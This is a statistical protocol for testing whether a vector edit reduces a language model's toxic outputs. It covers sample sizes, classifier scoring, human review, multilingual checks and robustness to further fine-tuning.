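The test below uses 1,000 prompts with 25 outputs each, which is enough for both common measures. If about 22% of prompts lead to at least one toxic output, the 95% margin of error on that figure is 2.6 percentage points.

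Outputs from the same prompt tend to be similar, so the 25,000 outputs provide less information than 25,000 from separate prompts would. If the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 25,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.1), or 7,400, outputs from separate prompts. This is still more than the roughly 4,700 per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

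1. Before generating anything, record the classifiers and their exact weights, the thresholds, the output length and the sampling settings.
2. Choose 1,000 prompts that played no part in making the vector or choosing λ. A reasonable mix is 400 ordinary prompts, 300 provocative ones and 300 that mention identity groups. Sample 25 outputs per prompt from both the original and the edited model.
3. Score all 50,000 outputs with two classifiers, at least one of which doesn't use Jigsaw's training data. For each model, report the share of outputs above 0.5 and above 0.8, and the share of prompts with at least one output above 0.5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, and report the three groups of prompts separately.
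4. Run a repetition detector on every output, and count blank or broken text as a failure. Compare how often the two models mention each identity group.
5. Use 200 outputs per model, each from a different prompt, for the relevance test. Label refusals in the same sample.
6. Give three independent readers 200 flagged and 300 unflagged outputs per model, in random order and without the model's name. If there are fewer than 200 flagged outputs, use all of them. Estimate the true toxicity rate from both groups.
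7. Repeat the test with at least 200 prompts for each kind of toxicity missing from the vector's training text, and for each other language the model will serve. The margin of error is then nearly 6 points, so only large differences will be clear. Have a fluent speaker read at least 100 outputs in each language.
8. Fine-tune copies of both models on about 15,000 harmless examples, and separate copies on about 650 toxic comments. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on all four, and compare each edited copy with the original model that had the same extra training.
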